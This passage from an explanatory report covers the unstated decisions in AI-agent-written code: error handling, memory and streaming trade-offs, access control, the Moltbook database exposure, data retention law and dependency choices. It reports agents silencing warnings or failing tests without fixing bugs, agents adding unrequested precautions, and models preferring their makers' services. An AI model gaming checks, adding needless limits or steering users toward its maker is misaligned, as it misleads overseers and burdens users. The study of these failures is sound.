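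Other work confirms that the problem exists but doesn't compare agents' code with human code. Columbia DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) lists exception and error handling among nine weaknesses that recurred across more than 15 applications built with five tools. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classifies coding assistants' failures and includes a category for agents that silence a warning, error or failing test without fixing the underlying bug.

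People mishandle exceptions too. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists improper exception handling among the typical defects of human-written Java, while the AI-generated Java had other faults, such as leftover debugging code. Few tests reach error-handling code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review. Tests missed 81.0% of the lines that agents had added inside Python error-handling blocks. The share in Java was 86.0%, but that figure is based on only 43 lines.

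### What performance choices trade away

Every performance choice saves one resource by using more of another or by giving up something the customer might want. Suppose a wholesale customer of the shop has 200,000 orders.

The choice of algorithm determines how the work grows with the data. If the export has to mark refunded orders among 200,000 orders and there are 10,000 refunds, searching the refund list for every order can take 2 billion comparisons. Putting the refunds into a lookup table first reduces this to roughly 210,000 steps but uses some memory. With 50 orders and 5 refunds, searching the list takes at most 250 comparisons, so the delay would be too short to notice.

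Batching means handling many items in one operation. An export of 200,000 orders that fetches each order's product details separately sends 200,000 database queries, which take 200 seconds at one millisecond each. Fetching the details for 1,000 orders at a time takes 200 queries. Each batch needs more memory than a single order, and a failed query affects 1,000 orders instead of one.

A cache stores a result for reuse. If the shop keeps each finished file for an hour, a second download within that hour starts at once, but the file will not include orders placed since it was made. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) describes similar trade-offs in other techniques. Running work in parallel shortens the wait but uses more processor time and memory, while compression reduces storage and network traffic but uses more processor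 time.

A timeout limits how long a program waits. Without one, a stuck query can hold its database connection indefinitely, and a few stuck queries may use up all the shop's connections. A five-second limit frees them quickly but also cuts off the wholesale customer, whose query is working normally and just takes longer. The program treats a timeout like any other error, so in the function above, a timeout halfway through the query would produce an incomplete file.

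### The export with 200,000 orders

If each order takes up 2 kB, loading all of them at once needs

200,000 × 2 kB = 400,000 kB = 400 MB.

Ten such downloads at once need 4 GB. The real figure is probably higher, because a program that builds the whole CSV text before sending it holds a second copy of the data. A server with 2 GB of memory would run out at about the fifth download. The operating system may then kill the program, which ends every customer's download without running any exception handler. A test with 50 orders uses only 100 kB, so it passes with either design.

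Streaming avoids the problem. If the program reads and sends 1,000 orders at a time, each download holds about 2 MB in memory, and ten at once hold about 20 MB. The database library also has to fetch the rows in batches, because some libraries fetch the complete result by default, even if the program then reads it row by row.

Streaming makes errors harder to report because a web server sends a status code, such as 200 for success or 500 for an internal error, before the data. A program that loads everything first can check whether the query worked before it sends anything, but a streaming program has to send the success code after reading only the first rows. If the query fails at order 120,000, the customer already has 60% of the file, and the program can no longer replace the reply with an error message. The best it can do is break the connection so that the browser can recognise an incomplete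 download. If a broad handler catches the exception and ends the reply normally, the browser will report that the download finished, even though 80,000 orders are missing.

A program can also stream the rows into a temporary file on the server and send the file once it is complete.

| Design | Memory for ten downloads | If the query fails halfway | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load everything, then send | 4 GB | The customer can get a clean error message | The server may run out of memory |
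| Stream to the browser | About 20 MB | The customer has a partial file | The program cannot withdraw its report of success |
| Stream to a temporary file, then send | About 20 MB | The customer can get a clean error message | Up to 4 GB of disk space, a longer wait, and files that something must delete |

The choices about memory and failures thus limit each other. If the product manager adds the line "the customer receives a complete file or an error message", direct streaming no longer meets the specification, and the shop has to use more memory or disk space. A person could approve both the line and the streaming code without noticing the conflict, because neither mentions the other.

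### How efficient agent-written code is

Early models wrote slow code. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (Chen et al., 2025) cites results from the EffiBench benchmark in which GPT-4's solutions to programming puzzles took, on average, 3.12 times as long to run as human reference solutions. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, reports that models "consistently underperform human experts in efficiency" on a successor to EffiBench covering six languages, with wider gaps in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript. Energy use shows the same pattern. *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine studies comparing generated with human code, of which eight found that the generated code did no better and one had mixed results. The human solutions in such tests are often written by people trying to make their code run fast,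 so they set a higher standard than everyday business software.

*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) measured the performance of 9,455 correct programs that 13 current models wrote in seven languages. The tasks were 99 programming puzzles and ten larger, computation-heavy programs. OpenAI's gpt-6-astra wrote the fastest code overall. On the tasks that gpt-6-astra and another model both solved, the other model's code took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long for the puzzles and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long for the larger programs, depending on the model. Twelve of the 13 models solved more than 90% of the puzzles, but a model's share of correct answers predicted the speed of its code poorly.

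Even gpt-6-astra's puzzle solutions took 1.73 times as long, on average, as the fastest correct solution that any of the 13 models found for the same puzzle in the same language. So some model could often write a faster program, but passing the tests did not reveal this. Rua and colleagues found no human solutions that fitted all their tasks, so their results cannot show whether current models have caught up with people. The results also provide little evidence about the choice between 400 MB and 2 MB, since the models were practically tied on memory for the puzzles, possibly because the language runtime used most of it.

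Puzzles also leave out databases and networks, where business software spends much of its time. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents* (2026) reports that excessive input and output operations were about eight times as common in AI code as in human code. An export that sends one query per order is an example. The figure comes from CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review and so has an interest in such findings.

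When explicitly asked for faster code, agents and people work similarly. Peng and colleagues compared 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, all submitted to open-source projects up to June 2026. Both groups used similar techniques, and about four in five pull requests in each gave some evidence that the change worked. Where the type of evidence was clear, 46.1% of the agents' pull requests relied mainly on benchmarks, compared with 57.2% of people's. Agents more often argued from the code alone that it should be faster, although the difference had closed by the end of the period.

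In both groups, only about half of the pull requests with evidence gave any performance figure, and few reported how much the change increased the use of other resources. A typical description might mention that a cache makes a page faster but omit how much memory the cache uses. Peng and colleagues classified what the pull requests reported and did not run the code, so they cannot say how many of the changes worked.

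Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the human ones. That gap may reflect distrust as much as quality. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) found that projects also rejected agents' performance changes more often than agents' other changes, and suggested trust or difficulty in verifying them as possible reasons. Reviewers could see from the titles of all these pull requests that they concerned speed. The shop's export would be submitted as a new feature, and nothing would prompt reviewers to ask how much memory it needs.

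### Where a simple default is enough

Most failures don't need their own handler. One handler at the outermost level of the program can log any exception and show the customer an error message, and the functions below can let exceptions propagate to it. This takes less code than a handler in every function, and it keeps failures visible. A fallback works well when the substitute is harmless and obvious, like a grey outline in place of a missing profile picture. A retry makes sense when the operation is safe to repeat, as long as the program stops after a few attempts and reports the error.

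Simple code is also right when the amount of data has a firm limit. If no customer can have more than 5,000 orders, a full export takes at most 10 MB of memory, and ten at once take at most 100 MB. Loading everything is then the better design, because streaming would save memory the server can spare but lose the clean error message. Likewise, a cache can wait until somebody has measured the export and found it too slow.

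Agents often take unnecessary precautions. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 pairs of programming tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed in a single fact, such as whether calls to a function could overlap, and in one of them that fact made a precaution unnecessary. Eight models took the precaution anyway in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the low end and Claude Opus 5 at the high end. The unneeded precautions included extra code, repeated tests, backups and requests for confirmation. The models still completed the task in 92.7% of the runs with an unneeded precaution. Twenty developers rated a sample of successful runs and would have accepted, without changes, 38% of those with unneeded precautions and 78% of those without.

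The same piece of code can be overly protective and also hide failures. The broad handler in `orders_for` is an unrequested precaution, and it also turns a failed query into a short file. The number of handlers in a program is therefore a poor measure of its safety.

The agents responded much more to stated limits on effort than to evidence that a failure could not happen. When something in the project showed that a failure could not happen, the average share of runs with guards, fallbacks or checks against it fell only from 39.2% to 30.2%. When the instructions limited effort, such as how many times to repeat a test, the share of runs that exceeded the limit fell from 78.5% to 26.4%. Luo and colleagues did not test limits on the amount of data, but "up to 200,000 orders per customer" would give an agent a reason to avoid loading everything at once, and "never more than 500" would give it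 a reason to keep the code simple.

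## Security defaults and data retention

An agent can add many precautions against failed queries and still let strangers read the data. Unlike poor error handling, a missing access check does harm even when nothing fails. If anyone can open the shop's download link, customers always get the right file, but strangers can get it too. A tester who checks the three lines of the specification acts as an honest customer and has no reason to request the file as a stranger.

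### Unsafe programs that meet every requirement

Suppose the shop shows each order on a page whose URL ends in the order number, such as 1041. The program has to look up order 1041, and it may or may not check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer. Customers can see their own orders with or without the check. Without it, a customer who changes the number to 1042 sees somebody else's name, address and purchases.

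The same omission does more damage when several companies, known as tenants, share one program and one database. Every query then needs a condition that limits it to one tenant's rows. If the program has 40 queries and the agent gets the condition right 99% of the time, independently for each query, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 67%. Testing with a single tenant will not reveal the mistake, because each query returns the same rows with or without the condition. A rule inside the database is safer because it applies to every query on the table.

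Customers would not notice whether the program hashes (irreversibly scrambles) their passwords with MD5 or bcrypt, but the choice determines how fast a thief with a copy of the database can test guesses. There are about 209 billion (26<sup>8</sup>) passwords of eight lowercase letters. A thief who can compute 10 billion MD5 hashes a second can try them all in 21 seconds. With bcrypt, which is deliberately slow, trying them all at 10,000 hashes a second takes 242 days. Adding a random value called a salt to each password before hashing prevents the thief from testing one guess against every account at once.

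*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes a model that wrote insecure code and added a comment warning that the code would be highly insecure in a real application. Anyone who reads the code can learn of the decision from the comment, but a product manager who approved only the specification may never open that file.

After a login, the program gives the browser a token that replaces the password on later requests. The shop's specification mentions signed-in customers but not how long they stay signed in. If the token never expires, anyone who uses a shared warehouse computer a month later can still download the orders.

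Open ports are easy to miss because they often come from one line of configuration. A port is a numbered address where a program accepts network connections. The database PostgreSQL normally uses port 5432. In the settings of Docker, a tool that runs programs in containers, `5432:5432` makes the database reachable from other machines unless a firewall blocks them. With `127.0.0.1:5432:5432`, only programs on the same machine can connect. The shop's program works with either line if it runs on that machine.

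Logs can expose data that is protected elsewhere. Recording every request in full is the easiest way to help developers find bugs, but a login request contains the password and an export request may contain the download link. Hashing passwords in the database achieves little if the log holds readable copies.

### Working code and secure code

Researchers measure how often agents handle such choices safely by testing whether the same code works and whether a known attack on it succeeds. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench; Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The three tasks for each vulnerability are to fill in functions, write whole files and rebuild a larger part of the project. The specifications described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that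 was both working and secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of working and secure code.

In one task, agents had to rebuild a feature that imports data from an uploaded archive. The specification required the program to parse each entry as YAML, a text format for structured data, but did not specify how. Kimi-K3 used the parser's default mode, which lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects inside the program. It wrote 33 checks, fixed a problem with corrupt archives and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the parser's safe mode and passed both sets of tests.

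Every task comes from a place where a real project had already had a vulnerability, and the selection favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes, so the results do not mean that three quarters of everyday agent-written code is vulnerable. Other work also reports high rates, though. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote for its tasks. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found at least one vulnerability in over 90% of 200 vibe-coded applications.

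In LSCBench, how often agents wrote working, secure code varied greatly with the kind of weakness. Across the six agents, 34.3% of attempts were working and secure when the danger was a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list. The figure fell to 18.3% for access control and 0.7%, or one attempt in 144, for information exposure, where the program reveals data it should withhold. Wu and colleagues suggest that careful programming includes memory checks even when the specification doesn't ask for them, whereas deciding who may see which data depends on a policy that the specification never states.

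An audit of 20 failed runs per model found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. GLM-5.3 tended to allow access whenever the specification was ambiguous. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns and secured the most tasks, so working longer did not help by itself. How agents use their time may matter more. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents whose working code was insecure were less than half as likely to have planned and tested effectively for hidden security risks as those whose working code was secure.

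LSCBench also repeated the tasks for four models with one extra sentence asking for a secure implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working, no reminder | Working and secure, no reminder | Working, with reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
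| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, adding the one-sentence security reminder improved results with little effort. These models could evidently avoid many of the vulnerabilities but had not done so unprompted. Even with the reminder, results stayed near the bottom for information exposure and for attacks that trick a server into contacting addresses it should refuse. A general instruction to be secure does not specify, for example, whether a warehouse clerk may see customers' phone numbers.

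More detailed security instructions can make code stricter than its users expect. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave Anthropic's models requirements selected from a security manual. On 59 Python tasks, the share passing all security tests rose from 44.1% to 78.0%, while the share passing both security and functional tests rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. On 28 web applications, where the tests included real attacks, the number of correct and secure solutions rose from 17 to 18.

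Some of the stricter programs failed because they rejected the test data. One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test registered a user with the password "pass1". The task set no minimum length, and the model and the benchmark's designers had made different choices. Farinha wrote the manual and ran each task once per condition, so the size of the security gain is uncertain. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar trade-off in four open-weight models, whose code became more secure but less often correct when they received relevant security information.

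### The Moltbook database

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, attracted wide attention in January 2026. Its founder said publicly that he wrote none of the code and only had a vision for the architecture. The site stored its data with Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases.

Supabase gives each project a Data API, an interface through which a web page can query the database directly. The page needs a key, which any visitor can find in its code. This is by design, because the key only identifies the project. The protection comes from two other settings. A grant determines whether a group of users, such as anonymous visitors, can use a table at all, and row-level security determines which rows they can use. For the shop's orders, the settings might look like this:

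```sql
grant select on orders to authenticated;
alter table orders enable row level security;
create policy "own orders" on orders
  for select to authenticated
  using (auth.uid() = customer_id);
```

The first line lets signed-in users read the table. The second turns on row-level security, which blocks every row that no policy allows. The policy then allows the rows whose customer number matches the user's.

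When Moltbook's developer built the site, Supabase's default settings let anonymous visitors read, add, change and delete rows in every new table in the project's public area unless row-level security was on. Supabase (2026) reports that its dashboard turned row-level security on for new tables, but that tables created with other tools or scripts could lack it. In 2025 the company had added warning labels and email alerts for unprotected tables. Moltbook's tables went live without row-level security, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* does not establish whether the AI tool ever mentioned this to the founder.

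Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found the key within minutes of browsing the site as ordinary visitors. They then asked the Data API for the names and secret tokens of three agents. Moltbook's table returned the tokens, whereas a protected table would have returned an empty list or an error. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent.

The database exposed 1.5 million such tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. Visitors could also change the data, which the researchers confirmed by editing a post.

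Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January 2026. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found it independently. Moltbook's team secured three tables by 23:29 and four more by 00:13. At 00:31 Wiz's researchers found that they could still edit posts, and the team blocked this 13 minutes later. The researchers then found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses, and the team secured everything by 01:00. Each repair covered only the tables and actions that somebody had noticed.

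Supabase (2026) announced on 28 April that new tables would, by default, be unreachable through the Data API until somebody writes an explicit grant. The change took effect for new projects on 30 May, and the company scheduled it for existing projects on 30 October. Existing tables keep their permissions. Supabase does not mention Moltbook in the announcement. It explains that a person used to review each database change and turn on row-level security, but agents and scripts now create tables without review.

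The new default replaces an implicit permission with an explicit grant in the code, which a reviewer can find, but the grant may still be wrong. When a grant is missing, the Data API returns an error with the command that would add it, and Supabase expects agents to use this hint to correct themselves. If the request came from an anonymous visitor, the suggested command gives anonymous visitors access. An agent that runs it without turning on row-level security recreates the original exposure.

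Applications built with Lovable had shown the same weakness a year earlier. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that a scan of 1,645 projects from a Lovable showcase found inadequate row-level security in 170. Lovable then added a security scanner, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a policy existed. A policy that allows every row would pass such a check. On one site, the rules worked for signed-in users, but Palmer bypassed them by removing the login information from the request, and added a record marked as paid. Palmer worked at Replit, a competitor of Lovable. The official entry for the vulnerability, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), notes Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data.

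Later counts show that the problem persists but not how much of it comes from AI. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that about 4,000 of 159,041 Lovable applications (2.5%) leaked private data. A Russian news article, *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* ("AI built the app but forgot to close the database"; Antipov, 2026), puts the number of such cases at over 16,000. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, the security firm UpGuard found 16,326 open databases by checking about 300,000 websites that use Supabase. UpGuard did not limit its check to AI-built sites, and people also leave databases open.

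Some building tools similarly publish the whole application openly unless the user changes a setting. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with such tools, of which about 5,000 contained sensitive company data. Most of the rest may well have been public on purpose, so a tool cannot pick the right setting without information about the application's purpose.

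### What one team could not delegate

*Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team at Tampere University used a language model to build two systems. One was a platform where project teams upload documents and teach a shared AI assistant through conversation. The other answered students' and researchers' questions from document collections. The language model quickly produced working routes, database models and interface components, but the developers had to design multi-tenancy, access control, memory policy and background processing deliberately.

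The specification required separation between projects from the start, but the model's early code left out the condition that limits a database query to one project, which could have let one project read another's data. Strictly speaking, this violated the specification and was not a silent decision. The developers added the missing conditions and tested them by creating several organisations and trying to reach one from another, both through the interface and with direct requests.

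The model could write the code that saved the assistant's memories, but the developers had to decide when something said in a conversation should become permanent knowledge. No correct answer existed until somebody chose one. They let the assistant learn from uploaded files, selected group messages that mentioned it, and administrators' feedback. When two pieces of information conflicted, the system paused the update until an administrator resolved the conflict. These rules also affect privacy, since a remark the assistant remembers may stay available long after the conversation ends.

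The report draws on the team's own records of two projects and does not count how often each problem occurred. Results might differ for another team or a newer model. But someone would still have to tell a more capable model which remarks the organisation wants to keep.

### How copies remain after deletion

A product manager who asks for a feature to download orders usually thinks of one file, but the software may create several more copies of those orders, each for a sensible technical reason.

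| Copy | Why it exists | How long it stays if nobody sets a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Developers need to trace errors | Until the logging system's default limit, if it has one |
| Backup | The shop has to recover lost data | As long as the backup schedule keeps it |
| Cached file | A repeated download is faster | Until the cache runs out of space or restarts |
| Temporary file | The program builds the export before sending it | Until a person or another program removes it |
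| Soft-deleted row | Staff can undo a mistaken deletion | Indefinitely |

With soft deletion, the program marks a row as deleted and hides it but leaves it in the database. Customers see their orders disappear, so the feature appears to work. If the agent later writes an export query that does not exclude marked rows, the deleted orders will appear in the exported file.

Backups can also keep a file after the program deletes it. Suppose the shop deletes each export after an hour and keeps nightly backups for 30 days. A customer creates a file at 01:30, the backup runs at 02:00, and the program deletes the file at 02:30. If the backup includes the export folder, a copy remains for 30 days. Whoever set that period was thinking about recovery from a broken disk, not about how long to keep exports.

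Failures can also extend retention. If the operating system kills the program when memory runs out, the line that deletes the temporary file never runs. A separate job that regularly removes old files would delete it, but the agent has to add one unprompted. Restoring an old backup can also bring back customer records that the shop has deleted since the backup was made, unless the shop keeps a list of deletions and applies them again.

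Deleting everything promptly can also be wrong. Tax law in many countries requires businesses to keep invoices for years, while the shop may have no reason to keep a customer's old delivery instructions. If both are in the same row, the program has to remove some fields and keep others instead of deleting or keeping the whole order.

There is very little evidence on how well agents handle logging and retention. In the closest measurement, a small one, Farinha searched the code of 28 generated web applications for controls on what goes into the logs. One application had such controls when the model received no security instructions, compared with 16 when it received the manual's requirements. The search did not test whether the controls worked. LSCBench's information exposure tests check what a program reveals, not how long it keeps data. A program that stored every export for ten years could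 pass the functional and security tests in these benchmarks.

### Decisions the law already requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The shop is the controller for the order export, whether a person or a coding agent wrote the code.

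Article 5's storage limitation principle allows the shop to keep data that identifies people only as long as its purposes require. The regulation does not specify a number of days, so the shop has to work out a period for each purpose and be able to demonstrate that it complies. Customers can also ask for erasure under Article 17, with exceptions for data the shop is legally required to keep.

Article 25 requires data protection by default, which applies to the kinds of choices that agents make. By default, the shop may process only the personal data that each purpose needs. This duty covers the amount of data, the extent of its processing, how long it is stored and how accessible it is. The default settings must also not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. An export that stays on the server forever behind a link that anyone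 can open is hard to reconcile with these requirements, even though it meets all three lines of the shop's specification.

The shop must also write some of these decisions down. Article 30 requires a record of processing that includes, where possible, the planned time limits for erasing each category of data. The exemption for organisations with fewer than 250 employees covers only occasional processing, so it does not apply to a shop's daily orders. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the exemption to organisations with fewer than 750 employees whose processing is unlikely to create a high risk. Article 13 requires the shop to tell customers how long it will store their data, or how it determines the period. If the shop promises to keep data for only 30 days but the agent never wrote a deletion job, the software will keep the data longer than promised.

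The GDPR only encourages software makers to design for data protection, unless they process the data themselves. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, binds manufacturers that sell products with digital elements in the EU. Annex I requires these products to have a "secure by default configuration", unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. It also requires protection against unauthorised access, a limited attack surface (which affects the choice of open ports), and a way for users to remove their data permanently. The manufacturer must carry out and document a risk assessment, which determines which of these requirements apply and how.

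The act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its main duties apply only from 11 December 2027. Products on the market before then have to meet the design requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those that affect older products.

An ordinary shop website is generally outside the act. If the shop also publishes a mobile app, the act probably covers the app and any server functions that the shop built for it and that the app needs to work. The same export code could then fall under the act because customers reach it through the app.

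## Choosing dependencies and their versions

The order export also runs code that neither the shop nor its agent wrote. To use a package, the agent adds a line such as `pandas==2.2.3` to the project's manifest, the file that lists its dependencies. A package manager then downloads the package from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A product manager who never opens the manifest will not know the line is there.

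### What one line in the manifest settles

| Step | Options for the CSV export | What the shop takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Write or import | Write the function, use Python's built-in module, or add a package | Its own bugs, or somebody else's release schedule |
| Which package | A small CSV writer or a large data-analysis package | The package's licence and its maintainers |
| Which version | The latest release or an older one | Any known vulnerabilities in that release |
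| How tightly to pin | Exactly one version, a range, or any version | Manual updates, or updates that nobody has tested |
| What comes with it | Every package that the chosen package needs | The same duties for packages that nobody at the shop chose |

Writing the function avoids a dependency, but the shop has to find any bugs itself. A function that only joins values with commas will split a product called "Mug, blue" into two columns. Python's built-in `csv` module handles this correctly and needs no line in the manifest. The data-analysis package pandas can also write CSV files and is a reasonable choice if the project already uses it. But for a single export, it is a lot of code to keep up to date, and it also installs NumPy and other packages. These indirect dependencies have the same access to customers' orders as the shop's own code.

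A dependency's licence can matter more than its code. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping a copyright notice. The GNU General Public License (GPL) requires anyone who distributes a program built on GPL code to offer the whole program's source code under the same terms. This requirement has little effect while the export runs on the shop's own server, but it matters if the code goes into a mobile app that customers install. Researchers have studied the versions agents choose much more than the licences. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a tool that checks those versions and leaves licence conflicts to future work.

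### Writing the code or adding a package

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to open-source projects. The agents added an import statement in 29.5% of the pull requests, but added a new dependency in only 1.3% (345). An import doesn't require a new dependency if it loads a built-in module or a package that the project already has. The 345 pull requests added 2,128 dependencies, an average of about six each, largely because a few of them created entire projects.

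*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests and counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents, of which about 24,000 (45%) were additions. The percentages are compatible because 1.3% is a share of pull requests and 45% is a share of changes, but the total number of additions is eleven times as high.

The difference between the samples is too small to explain this. Singla and colleagues included all 33,596 agent pull requests in the collection and covered seven package ecosystems, while Twist and Zhang covered only four languages. The 6,836 pull requests that Twist and Zhang left out would need to contain almost 22,000 dependency additions, or more than three each, compared with 0.08 each in those they studied.

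The teams therefore probably counted different things. Twist and Zhang ignored lock files, in which the package manager records the exact version of every installed package, including indirect dependencies. Singla and colleagues describe counting changes in manifests and do not mention lock files. If they also counted changes in lock files, one new package could appear as dozens of additions. Twist and Zhang may also have missed additions, because they found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, although agents imported external libraries in 38.1% of those pull requests. Until somebody reconciles the counts, the claim that agents rarely add dependencies depends on one team's method.

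Agents have more freedom in new projects. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Claude Code to add features such as caching and payments to four small starter projects, without naming any tool. They identified a main choice in 2,073 of 2,430 responses. In 12% of these, the agent wrote the feature itself, so custom code was more common than any single product.

The share of custom code has since grown. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeats the prompts with newer models and reports custom code in 21.4% of Fable 5's choices and 20.5% of Opus 4.8's, against 11% for the older Sonnet 4.5. For caching, the share rose from zero with Sonnet 4.5 to 57% with Fable 5. All 16 of Fable 5's hand-written caches came with a note naming Redis, a widely used data store, as the later replacement. The approver learns of the decision if the note is in the agent's closing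 summary, but may miss it if it is a comment in the code.

A hand-written cache is often enough for a small program. Writing a login system by hand is riskier, and Fable 5 did so in 64% of the authentication choices. In one project the agent built a login that ran entirely in the browser, partly because Supabase needed an account and keys that, it explained, "only you can create". Visitors can change anything that runs in their own browser, so a login like this cannot protect data on a server.

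Amplifying sells research and testing to companies that make developer tools. In the February study, Claude Code itself extracted the choices from the responses. Ong and Vikati checked 50 responses labelled as custom code and found that about 80% were labelled correctly. The starter projects contained little code, so the results may not apply to older software, where agents tend to follow what is already there.

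### Which package, and whose service

When Claude Code chose an existing product in Ong and Vikati's test, it often chose the same one within a category. GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other jobs when code changes, accounted for 94% of the choices in its category. Stripe accounted for 91% in payments and shadcn/ui for 90% in interface components. Redux, a well-known package for managing an application's data, was never the main choice. The three models agreed on the leading tool in 18 of 20 categories when Ong and Vikati compared choices within the same programming language.

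Fable 5's most frequent choice also differed between projects in 13 of the 20 categories. For deployment, it always chose the hosting company Vercel for a website built with Next.js, but most often chose Docker for a Python service. Amplifying also reports different choices when people ask the same questions in English and Chinese. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a frequent choice is better or merely more common in the training data.

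Some packages also commit the shop to a supplier. If the agent uses Amazon's library to store the export files, the shop needs an Amazon account, pays Amazon's prices and has to rewrite that code to switch suppliers. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models prefer services from companies connected with their makers, using 20 tasks that several cloud providers' services could perform. It measured how often each model chose the connected company's services, then subtracted the rate at which three unconnected models chose those services for the same tasks.

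Six of the ten connected models showed a statistically significant preference when they answered in one response. The largest difference was 18.8 percentage points, and it rose to 39.2 points when models worked as agents to build ten-file projects. Early choices also carried over to later files. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in the first file, it chose Google about 90% of the time in four later files whose tasks, such as translating text, did not depend on the first. Showing the models a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce the preference.

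Catal and colleagues measured only the code that models wrote, so their results don't explain why a model would favour its maker's services. It might have seen more of that company's documentation. They tested no Anthropic models, and newer models may behave differently. The preference can also come from the product built around the model. According to Amplifying, OpenAI's Dots agent builds applications on OpenAI's platform by default, and a company can set such a default through the product's tools and instructions.

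A model may also name a package that does not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers from five models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. The five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker can register such a name and wait for somebody to install it, which is called slopsquatting. Only about 1% of the invented names became real packages within six months, but at least 23 suggested names had previously hosted malware. The models had no tools in this test. An agent that tries to install an unregistered name gets an error and can correct itself, but once an attacker registers the name, the installation succeeds.

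### Vulnerable versions in real projects

An old version of a real package can still be unsafe. Singla and colleagues checked whether the versions that agents and people chose had vulnerabilities that were already public when each pull request appeared.

| Measure | Agents | People | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version has a known vulnerability | 2.46% | 1.64% | All versions added or updated: 37,574 by agents, 40,110 by people |
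| A patched version already existed | 86.58% | 83.31% | The vulnerable versions only: 924 and 659 |
| The fix needs a new major version | 36.8% | 12.9% | The vulnerable versions only |

The first row leaves out removals. With them included, the figures are 1.73% of dependency changes for agents and 1.03% for people. The 36.8% is a share of the vulnerable versions agents chose, not of everything they installed. Of all the versions agents added or updated, about 0.9% were vulnerable and needed a major upgrade to fix, compared with 0.2% for people.

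In a version number such as 2.31.0, the 2 is the major version, the 31 the minor version and the 0 the patch. By convention, maintainers raise the major number when a release may break programs that use the package. If fixing the vulnerability requires a major upgrade, the shop's own code may need rewriting, and an agent cannot always do that. In *Update from Hell* (2026), a benchmark of 203 real cases in which a dependency upgrade broke the program, the best of ten agent configurations repaired 100.

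Agents also introduced more vulnerabilities (924) than they fixed (826), while people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. This difference may be due more to the kind of work than to judgement. People's pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes and agents' fewer than two, so people may have submitted more pull requests solely to update packages. Singla and colleagues did not know whether the two groups had similar tasks and present the human figures only as context. A higher share of the flaws in people's vulnerable choices were critical, at 23.3% compared with 12.0% for agents.

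### Why models remember old versions

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow. When the prompt required a version number in a comment beside every import, 36.70% to 55.70% of the tasks, depending on the model, involved at least one version with a known vulnerability.

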